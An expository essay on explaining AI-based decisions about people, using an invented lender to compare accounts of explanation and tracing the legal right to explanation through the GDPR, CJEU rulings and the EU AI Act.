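# Explaining AI-based determinations and predicting the behaviour of advanced AI

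## AI-based determinations and the demand for explanation

An AI-based determination is a decision about a person or a case that an AI system makes or largely settles, such as when a bank's software turns down a loan application or a screening program ranks one job applicant below another. The phrase appears in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI and its policy questions that the White House released in October 2016. Its summary reports that people concerned about transparency wanted not only access to data and algorithms but also "some form of explanation for any AI-based determination". It adds that AI experts had cautioned that there were "inherent challenges in trying to understand and predict" how advanced AI systems behave.

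Both the demand and the caution came out of five public workshops that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-hosted between May and July 2016, which more than 2,000 people attended in person. Speakers often cited the risk scores that some US judges used in sentencing and bail hearings. That May, ProPublica journalists had published evidence that one commercial tool produced racially biased scores. Hiring raised a similar worry, since a model trained on past hiring decisions can reproduce their bias. One speaker compared AI to an administrative agency. Government delegates authority to an agency for its expertise, then constrains it with due process, oversight and limits on its powers. Some speakers wanted an equivalent theory for delegating decisions to machines. The comparison captures one purpose of explanation, holding a decision-maker to account, but people want explanations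 for other purposes too.

The experts said they were cautious because the systems are complex and use large volumes of data. The Council's own account of the difficulty differs from the usual picture of a black box. A person who cannot explain a decision typically has too little information, in that the choice "felt right" and they cannot say why. Anyone who holds a trained model's file has the whole decision procedure in exact numbers, but there "may be simply too much information to interpret clearly". The advanced systems of 2016 were also narrow, labelling images or translating text. Experts have since repeated the warning about far more general systems.

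### Models, weights and training

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical rule that turns inputs into an output. Each input, such as an applicant's income, is called a feature. (Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use the same word for a pattern of activity that represents something.) The rule also contains adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, which determine how the inputs combine. The Council compared a model to a box with knobs on the front, where the box applies a rule and the knobs control which rule it applies.

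In older "expert systems", programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their criteria into code. Machine learning uses past cases instead. A company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins collects old log-in attempts, marks the ones that turned out to be fraudulent, and divides the collection into a training set and a test set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to do well on an objective function, a formula that rewards a close match to the training set and usually also rewards simpler rules. No one writes down a reason for any particular weight. The company then tries the finished model on the test set to estimate how well it will do on new cases.

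A neural network is a model that consists of many small units in layers, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. The output goes to units in the next layer. In image recognition, the first layer might respond to simple patterns in the raw picture, the second to patterns of those patterns, and so on. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a very large neural network. Its developers train it on huge quantities of text, first to predict the next word or word-fragment and then to respond usefully to requests. Large language models commonly have billions of parameters, compared with the hundreds of millions in the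 models the Council wrote about.

### The name classifier and the case for testing

The Council held that an algorithm can be biased even when its designers are not, and that it is a common misconception to think an algorithm does whatever its designers choose. It took an example from Moritz Hardt's *How big data is unfair* (2014), an essay by a computer scientist for general readers. Suppose an online service trains a model to tell real names from false ones, so that it can cancel fake accounts. The model might learn the rule that a name is probably false if the first name occurs only once in the data. This rule has some value across the whole population, because people who invent names tend to choose fanciful ones. But in a small ethnic group with its own first names, many real names will also occur only once, because so few people in the data could share them, and real people will lose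 their accounts. This happens even though nobody gave the group special treatment and the data represented the population correctly.

Hardt instead emphasized that names are far more diverse in some ethnic groups. Hardly anyone in those groups shares a name, so a rare name is ordinary there, even though it suggests a fake profile among white Americans. If a small sample causes the errors, a larger one should reduce them, because more of the group's names will recur. If the names really are that diverse, a larger sample helps much less, and the rule that treats rare names as suspect is wrong for that group.

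Hardt also pointed out that an overall accuracy figure gives little information. A classifier with a 5% error rate might be wrong about half of the ethnic names and right about all the others (if ethnic names make up a tenth of the total).

Extensive testing is one response when even well-meaning developers cannot foresee such results. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued at the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control that it was the most effective way to minimise the risk of unintended outcomes, because AI algorithms were opaque. He said developers should make a long list of the kinds of bad outcome that could occur, then build many specialised tests to look for them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists Moore on the programme for 27 June 2016, a technical day before the public event.

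The Council supported this with the case of a photo-captioning model that captioned some close-up photos of dark-skinned people "gorilla". Its developers had tested it and found it accurate on a high percentage of photos overall. It would have helped to test how the model labelled human faces in particular and have people review the results. Similarly, a test that broke errors down by ethnic group would have exposed the fault in Hardt's classifier.

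Still, such a list includes only the failures that somebody thought of. The Council noted that researchers could construct images that look like random noise to a person but that a trained model confidently labels as a specific object. Few developers had probably listed that failure before someone demonstrated it. Carnegie Mellon University noted in its announcement of the workshop that some systems keep changing their behaviour as they learn, and interact with other systems that are also changing. A test result can therefore go out of date. Moore's proposal is mostly about prediction, and even a very thorough set of tests does not give a refused applicant a reason for the refusal.

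In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, the AI researcher Alan Bundy (2017) recommended the Council's work as balanced but found a gap in its treatment of explanation. Bundy argued that doctors take professional responsibility for their decisions and cannot accept a machine's diagnosis uncritically without some account of the reasoning behind it. He said the Council had recognised that such accounts are hard to extract but had not discussed how to fix the problem. This is a little harsh, since the Council did mention research on interpretability. But the other measures it described, which were monitoring a system in use, testing it on synthetic cases and publishing its technical details, are forms of testing or disclosure rather than explanation, so the complaint seems fair.

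A companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the programme that coordinates US federal computing research, discussed the subject further and made explanation a research goal. It stated that decision trees, which reach a result through a chain of simple questions, have built-in explanations but are generally less accurate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later described this more cautiously, as a trade-off that organisations might face in some cases.

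### An invented lender

A small example helps to keep the later arguments concrete. The lender, the formula and the applicant are all invented. The lender gives each applicant a score S:

S = 40 + I − D − 10M, minus a further 10 if M = 1 and D is above 10

I is the applicant's income and D is the applicant's debt, both in thousands. M is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 50.

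Ana has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, so I = 30, D = 12 and M = 1. The main part of the formula gives 40 + 30 − 12 − 10 = 48. Because she has missed a payment and her debt is above 10, she loses another 10 points. Her score is 38, and the lender refuses her.

Anyone can inspect this formula by hand. Each number in it has a meaning: an extra thousand of income adds one point, and an extra thousand of debt usually subtracts one. The only complication is written out in the last term, which subtracts 10 points for a missed payment if the person has little debt and 20 if they have more. A network with billions of weights can't be inspected this way. Reading just one billion of them at one per second would take almost 32 years, and the reader would learn little, because a typical weight has no meaning by itself. It multiplies a number that other weights produced, and its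 effect on the output depends on later layers. While only one term in the lender's formula makes the effect of one input depend on another, such dependence occurs throughout a large network, so nobody can work out each input's contribution separately and add them up.

### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and prediction

People often treat transparency, interpretability, explanation and prediction as near-synonyms, though they differ. Transparency means making a system's data, code, model or process available for inspection, which the lender can do by posting its formula online. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. The lender's formula is highly interpretable because following it takes only addition and subtraction. An explanation gives the reason for a particular output in a form its audience can understand and use.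 Ana's might be that a missed payment, together with a debt above 10, took 20 points off her score and left her below 50. Prediction means saying what a system will do before it does it. A friend of Ana's with an income of 35, a debt of 5 and no missed payments can work out a score of 70 and expect approval. The four terms are easy to confuse in this case because, once the lender publishes its formula, people can understand it, explain its outputs and predict them with little extra effort.

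Official documents use these terms inconsistently. NITRD treated "explainability" and "transparency" as a single research challenge. A draft taxonomy of AI risk from NIST (2021) used "explainability" to mean whether people can easily understand a model's operations, which is close to interpretability as defined above, and "interpretability" to mean whether the output helps someone make a meaningful decision. Two documents can therefore appear to agree or disagree when they are discussing different things.

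A developer can publish every weight of a large language model even though nobody, including the developer, can explain why it gave a particular answer. People can also predict a system's behaviour without being able to explain it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence (2023)*, a position paper by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%. System A's performance depends on how winding the road is, and system B's depends on the fog. For systems E and F the pattern is complicated, if there is one at all. A forecaster can find B's weakness from a record of conditions and outcomes alone, and a passenger who knows about it can stay at home on foggy days without knowing how the software works.

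The same researchers argue that prediction should come first. When a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, they hold that whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether an engineer can explain it afterwards. Ordinary users also seem to care about predictability. *Perceived System Predictability (2026)* develops a scale for how predictable people find automated systems. In the interviews for the paper, most participants brought up predictability without prompting, and one expected a system to become more predictable with experience of it.

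The priority seems right for robots and cars, but it fits decisions about people less well. Ana could know for certain, weeks ahead, that the lender would refuse her and still have no reason for the refusal that she could check for mistakes or dispute.

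## What counts as an explanation of a decision

When Ana asks the lender why it refused her, it could give several true answers. It could list what went into her score, compare her with someone who got a loan, or defend the rule it used. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied which answers people accept as explanations, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on the subject. Miller complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions rather than this research, although the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

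### Causes, contrasts and reasons

Most accounts start with causes. The philosopher David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. Under a common counterfactual test, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Ana's missed payment passes this test, because without it she would have scored 40 + 30 − 12 = 58. Her debt also passes, because if she had owed 10 instead of 12, she would have avoided the extra penalty and scored exactly 50. So does her income, because an income of 42 would also have brought her to 50. A formal version by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl adds that a cause must contain nothing superfluous. The missed payment and the low income do not count together as one cause under that version, because changing the missed payment is enough to change the result.

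People do seem to think this way. In an experiment that Miller describes, participants watched two balls collide near a gate and judged what would have happened without the collision. Eye-tracking equipment recorded their eyes following the path the ball would have taken.

Ana now has three causes, and she could find more by asking why she missed the payment or why the lender set its cut-off at 50. Miller argues that showing someone a causal chain is not enough to explain an event to them. People rarely want the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes, largely by comparing what happened with what could have happened instead.

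On the contrastive account, a person who asks why something happened wants to know why it happened rather than something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Suppose the lender approved Ben, who has the same income and debt as Ana but has never missed a payment. Ana's missed payment explains why the lender refused her rather than Ben. Now suppose Cara has the same income as Ana and one missed payment, but a debt of 8. She scores 52 and gets her loan. The missed payment can't explain why the lender refused Ana rather than Cara, because they both have one, so the explanation is Ana's larger debt.

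Lipton thought contrastive questions were easier to answer than plain ones, since the answer only has to cite what differs between the two cases. But people often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind, so whoever answers has to guess it. Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a hidden foil, and think that people who are just curious may want a full causal explanation. This matters less for refused applicants, who mostly ask because they expected a different result.

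Miller also found that statistics alone make weak explanations, so telling Ana that "most people with your record default" will satisfy her less than explaining why they default. Another of Miller's findings is that explanation is social, in that a good explainer adjusts the answer to what the listener already believes.

People also use "why" to ask about purpose, which neither causes nor contrasts fully cover. The philosopher Daniel Dennett separated "how come?" from "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, whereas ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them round. Arithmetic is enough to explain how Ana's score came about, but she would have to ask somebody at the lender what the extra 10-point penalty is for.

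Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, shows why a lender's reason for using a factor can matter. A mortgage applicant is refused and learns that a short loan history made the difference. The lender might use loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or because it correlates with wealth. The cause of the refusal is the same in both cases, but the second reason is arguably less fair and could entrench existing inequality. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, distinguishes the reasons a decision-maker acted on from the reasons that actually count in favour of the decision, and calls an account of the latter a normative explanation. A lender could sincerely offer a normative explanation ("people like you usually default") without revealing how it reached its decision.

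### A test drawn from the law

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, took a more practical route. They were a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, most of them at Harvard, and they looked at what US law already expects from human decision-makers. The law varies a lot in when it demands an explanation. A judge who hands down a criminal sentence must give one, for instance, and nobody can compel a jury to. They found much more agreement on content. An explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced the output, which means answering at least one of these questions:

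- What were the main factors in the decision? For Ana they were the missed payment and a debt above 10. Courts ask this to check that a decision-maker considered something required, such as a child's interests in a custody case, or ignored something forbidden.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Without the missed payment, yes. The question is most useful when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses.
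- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one? Cara owes less than Ana, and the difference takes her below the point where the extra penalty starts.

The group argued that AI systems can usually meet this test without anyone disclosing the model. An applicant doesn't need to follow the bits passing through a computer, just as nobody asks a loan officer to describe the signals passing through their neurons. Someone with access to the system can change one input in the applicant's record, run the model again and see whether the output changes. If changing only the applicant's race turns a refusal into an approval, that would be enough for a legal complaint, and the company could keep its code secret.

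They also gave a way to check such explanations. An explanation is locally faithful if the output it implies matches the model's output, both for the applicant in question and for applicants who differ slightly. A regulator could measure how often a company's explanations pass this test, and could allow some exceptions where a complicated rule is worth having.

This is convincing for a lender with a dozen named inputs. It is harder to do for a system that takes in photographs or raw text, as the group acknowledged. To test whether a face-recognition system discriminates by gender, someone would need a second face identical except for gender. The company must also have stored the inputs, and it may be unable to run the test if a lawsuit depends on a factor it never recorded. An applicant who never sees the model also has to trust whoever ran the test.

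### What the explanation is for

A correct answer to one of these questions may still be useless to the person who receives it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three purposes that explanations serve: justification, recourse and contestability.

Justification concerns whether the lender should use the formula at all. That depends on how often the model is wrong across all applicants, whether it is wrong more often for some groups, and whether it predicts the right thing. (Healthcare costs, for example, may be a poor measure of how much care people need.) Ordinary applicants can't work this out for themselves, so experts have to produce the evidence, and the public needs grounds to trust them. Because this evidence is about applicants as a whole, a lender with excellent evidence for its model could still be wrong about Ana.

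Recourse is what Ana can do to get a different decision in future. She could pay off 2 thousand of her 12 thousand in debt and apply again. Telling her this is useful if she accepts that the refusal was correct and the lender is being honest with her. It would not help to tell her that the lender would have approved her if she were younger, even if that were true.

Contestability means having enough information to demand that the lender revoke its past decision. For Huang and Grote, that information must show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to win it. Suppose Ana paid on time but a clerk recorded the payment wrongly. She needs to see that the lender's file says M = 1. Following advice to pay off debt would eventually get her a loan, but it would cost her 2,000 and leave the mistake in place. The lender may prefer to give such advice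 because it doesn't expose the lender's errors. That is why Huang and Grote describe contesting a decision as adversarial and recourse as cooperative.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers how the model behaves in general. Anything the lender might say about why it refused Ana is local, while "income raises the score and debt lowers it" is global. A global statement can be correct and still mislead an individual. For example, "a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points" would be true of every applicant with a debt of 10 or less, but a missed payment lowered Ana's score by 20.

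Justification mostly calls for global information and recourse for local information, while contestability can call for either. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It assumed that each person had earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone with seasonal work might earn 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing, and claim benefits only in the second half. The algorithm would treat them as earning 1,000 a fortnight throughout and might issue a debt notice. Once the general method was public, people could see why it was wrong about them and get the mistake corrected, without a separate explanation of their own case.

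### Faithful and intelligible explanations

People want an explanation to be understandable and faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the output. These aims conflict because a short explanation is easier to understand but has to leave things out. For example, a short explanation of why the lender refused Ana is that it refuses anyone who has missed a payment. A longer one is that it refuses anyone who has missed a payment, owes more than 10 and earns less than 42.

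| Applicant | Actual decision | Short explanation implies | Longer explanation implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (income 30, debt 12, missed payment) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Ana without the missed payment | approve | approve | approve |
| Ana with a debt of 8 | approve | refuse | approve |
| Ana with an income of 45 | approve | refuse | approve |
| Someone with an income of 15, a debt of 8 and a missed payment | refuse | refuse | approve |

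The short explanation is easy to remember, but it is wrong about two of the three changes to Ana's record, and it might persuade her that paying off debt is pointless. The longer one is right about all of them. It fails for the last applicant, who is unlike Ana, so it is a decent local explanation and a bad global one. Two more conditions were enough to repair the local explanation because the lender's formula has only three inputs and one term in which two of them interact. A model with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs that could interact, and nobody would read an explanation that covered them all. (Matching outputs is also only a proxy for faithfulness. Two rules can agree on every case that somebody tests and still work differently inside.)

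Incentives can widen the gap between the explanation people are given and the true cause of a decision. Miller suggests that if the aim is to gain someone's trust, a convincing explanation might sometimes be better than the true cause. A company that wants to avoid complaints could use this to justify giving convincing explanations instead of true ones.

### Whether people are owed explanations

Doshi-Velez and colleagues observed that society generally demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. A loan refusal meets the first two conditions. The third is harder for Ana to meet, because she may have no reason to suspect an error until she gets an explanation.

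Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations of decisions made by institutions that have power over them and that they can't realistically avoid, whether or not those institutions use computers. Because a right limits what decision-makers may do, on this account it must protect an important and widespread interest, do so better than the alternatives, and not impose too great a burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. Vredenburgh compares a person who lacks these abilities to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him and so can neither obey the law nor appeal.

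Vredenburgh argues that most people need an explanation to challenge a decision, even when there is evidence of wrongdoing. Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Nobody explained the rejections, yet his father was able to file a discrimination complaint. This might suggest that evidence of wrongdoing is enough, but Vredenburgh points out that Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Most people would not see from a test score that anything was wrong, and would need to know why the employer considered the test relevant to the job.

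Cost is a more serious difficulty. A detailed explanation may be accurate but unreadable, a simple one may be useless, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers owe people the rules in high-level terms, the reasons for those rules, general information about what leads to success, and free help from experts. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. Vredenburgh's version of the right requires less information about Ana's own case than Doshi-Velez and colleagues' test does, and more about the lender's reasons.

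Taylor doubts that even this is available. First, it may be impossible to find out reliably which factors made a difference in a very complex system. Second, the most useful explanations often give reasons, and asking software for its reasons is odd, like asking a cloud why it rained. Third, the right to an explanation would expose institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. Taylor would rather judge automated decisions by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich.

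The first point is partly empirical, and rerunning the model with changed inputs partly answers it. The second seems weaker against Vredenburgh, who wants the reasons of the people who chose the rule. Taylor accepts that software might have reasons "by proxy" but points out that companies usually keep their reasons secret. Companies can change that policy, though. Taylor also admits it is unclear how well outcomes would serve individual autonomy. Ana wouldn't learn about the clerk's mistake from a finding that the lender treats people fairly overall.

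In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar uses of science in public policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare to support a right. But it is hard to know how rare they are when the people affected receive no explanation. Even if they are rare, the right could still be justified, just as appeals courts are worth having even if most verdicts are sound.

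Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo object, in a 2025 paper that Huang and Grote summarise, that laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use explanations of algorithms. Grote and Paulo favour something closer to the regulation of medicines, with independent institutions checking that models are safe. Huang and Grote (the same Grote) reply that this leaves out the individual's own agency. They still take the lack of knowledge seriously and, like Vredenburgh, suggest caseworkers to address it.

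Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that some decisions have no criteria fixed in advance, so the decision-maker has to discover what matters. Requiring explanations that are both true and open to checking would, they argue, make such decisions less accurate, whether a person or a machine makes them. They conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to an explanation. Legality, fairness or trust may still require one in particular cases. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) offers another basis, a duty to give proper consideration to the person whose case it is. The case for a universal right to a detailed, personal explanation therefore looks doubtful. It is much easier to defend a narrower duty to tell people the rule and the reasons for it, show them the data on file and give them someone to ask.

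### The double-standard objection

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people judge automated and human decisions inconsistently, holding automated ones to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row. Shoppers picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory instead of observing the real cause. The study shows that a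 sincere explanation can be false. It is weaker evidence of how often a loan officer's explanation would be false, because an officer working from written criteria has real reasons to report, unlike a shopper choosing between identical stockings.

People also seem to overestimate how well they understand others. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues use this to explain why the public worries about opaque algorithms but not about judges, recruiters and doctors, who don't have to explain every decision either.

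Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, states the objection as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is open to doubt even if the first is true, because if loan officers give unreliable reasons, that may be an argument for demanding more of them as well. Vredenburgh's right avoids the charge of a double standard because it applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as software. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations.

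One practical difference supports them. A lender can rerun Ana's stored application through its model as often as it likes, changing a single input each time, but nobody can return a loan officer to the moment of decision and change only the applicant's race. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that people have an advantage too, since they can answer questions that nobody planned for, while an AI system can do so only if its designers stored the right information. They recommended holding both to the same standard for the time being, so that an AI system would have to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to.

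Another response is to keep a person in charge. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) argues that decisions supported by opaque systems can remain explainable, provided that AI doesn't largely replace the human decision-maker. But this relies on people knowing their own reasons. An officer who sees a low score and refuses Ana may sincerely say her debt was the reason. The officer may be no more reliable about the score's influence than the shoppers were about the influence of the stockings' position.

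## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

Since 1995, European law has given people some access to the logic of automated decisions about them. The EU rewrote that law in 2016, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether the new version entitled anyone to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's highest court held that it does. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision.

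### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, took effect in 2018. The dispute was about how three parts of it fit together:

- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.
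- Articles 13, 14 and 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Articles 13 and 14 cover what an organisation must tell people without being asked, and Article 15 covers what they can request.
- Recital 71, in the preamble, lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help judges interpret a law but are not binding by themselves.

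Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, predicted that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation. They based this mostly on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". They thought an adequate explanation would at least relate a model's inputs to its predictions, so that someone could tell which features mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. They doubted this was possible for a large neural network. They were writing for machine-learning researchers and spent little time on the legal argument.

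In 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist…*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in much more detail for the opposite conclusion. They pointed out that only the recital mentions an explanation of a decision, and that legislators had considered putting one in the binding text but left it out. They also argued that because an organisation has to give the information in Articles 13 and 14 before it decides anything, that information can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they thought it probably meant the same thing, even though people can use it after a decision. They concluded that the regulation gives people only a limited "right to be informed". On this reading, the lender could satisfy the law by telling Ana that it considers income, debt and missed payments, without telling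 her which of them led to her refusal.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and must at least enable that person to use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who fully understands it and has the inputs can work out why it decided as it did. Ana, for example, could calculate her score of 38 from the formula and her three numbers. This second argument helps much less when no applicant could follow the model, so the argument about contesting decisions seems stronger.

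### SCHUFA and the company behind the score

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide whether the rules on automated decisions apply to a company that supplies a score to the decision-maker. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the rules did not apply to it because the bank had made the decision.

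The CJEU disagreed in December 2023. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), the court ruled that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the lender would have to give the applicant information that it didn't have, while the agency that had the information would have no duty to disclose it.

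The ruling left open how much an agency has to explain. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, had suggested that people should learn both the weight of each factor across all decisions and the reasons for their own result. National courts had often required less. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had held that aggregate weights were enough.

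### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with an Austrian customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her anything more. It had already disclosed a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

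That ruling became final, but the agency still gave CK nothing more. She asked Vienna's city council to enforce it. The council refused because it thought the agency had already done enough, so she went to court again. The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to decide exactly what the agency owed her, and it appointed an expert, who listed:

- the personal data about her that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
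- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages that all score alike.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether it had described the rule truthfully. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had given her showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on a profile in which she was unable to pay €10 a month.

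### What the Court decided

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. The CJEU started with the words "meaningful information". Their equivalents in other languages variously suggest information that is useful, relevant or important, and the CJEU treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered why people need the information. Their right to contest automated decisions can't fully protect them if they don't understand the reasons for those decisions. In paragraph 57, citing recital 71, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

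The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, and must be concise and easy to understand. In paragraph 59 the Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. A layperson could learn very little from either, even if it were complete. A company can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complex. Goodman and Flaxman had wondered how anyone could explain a neural network's weights, and under this ruling the company that chose to use the network has to deal with that problem.

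In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Ana's lender, for example, could tell her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment or with a debt of 10. But the Court held only that the Vienna court "could" find such an explanation sufficient. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court still decides the dispute.

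The Court kept the explanation separate from the right to check one's data. Under the opening words of Article 15, CK can get a copy of her personal data, including the credit profile the agency generated about her. Ana would need a copy of her own data to spot a clerk's mistake about her missed payment, because a statement about her debt would not reveal it.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow this general exclusion, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must hand the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

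This compromise is reasonable, and it addresses the expert's proposal to release a year of other people's scores. CK may never see those scores, but a judge could use them to check what the agency told her. However, she has to start a legal process first, which few people would do over €10 a month.

The Court's ruling is closest to Selbst and Powles's position, because it based the right on the phrase "meaningful information" and justified it by the need to contest decisions. Wachter and colleagues were correct that the binding text never mentions an explanation of a decision, but the Court did not think that mattered. The earlier rulings that aggregate weights are enough are also now hard to defend, because the right covers the individual result.

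The right still has a large gap because it applies only to solely automated decisions, including those that draw strongly on an automated score. If a loan officer really weighs Ana's score against other evidence before refusing her, she may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

### Other laws compared

Some newer European laws narrow this gap. Lenders in the United States never had it, because the duty there does not depend on automation.

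| Law | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The decision is solely automated and has significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, and usually human intervention and a chance to contest |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision |
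| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with significant effects is based on the output of a high-risk system | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant decision is solely automated | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit, by any method | The specific principal reasons |

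For a borrower like Ana, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 is probably the most useful of the European laws. Górski notes that its threshold is much lower than the GDPR's, since the credit check only has to involve automated processing. Borrowers keep the right to an explanation even if a loan officer takes part. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026 through national legislation, so the details depend on where the borrower lives.

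Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision, including many in hiring, education and public benefits. It also applies when a person makes the final decision using the system's output. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" (RGPD, *Article 86*). People can invoke this right only if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right, which is why Górski thinks it won't cover credit scoring. AlgoSoc also expects it to have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it.

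The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems in the areas that Article 86 covers, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* leaves it with the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so it appears to be in force already. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could rely on Article 86 before they apply.

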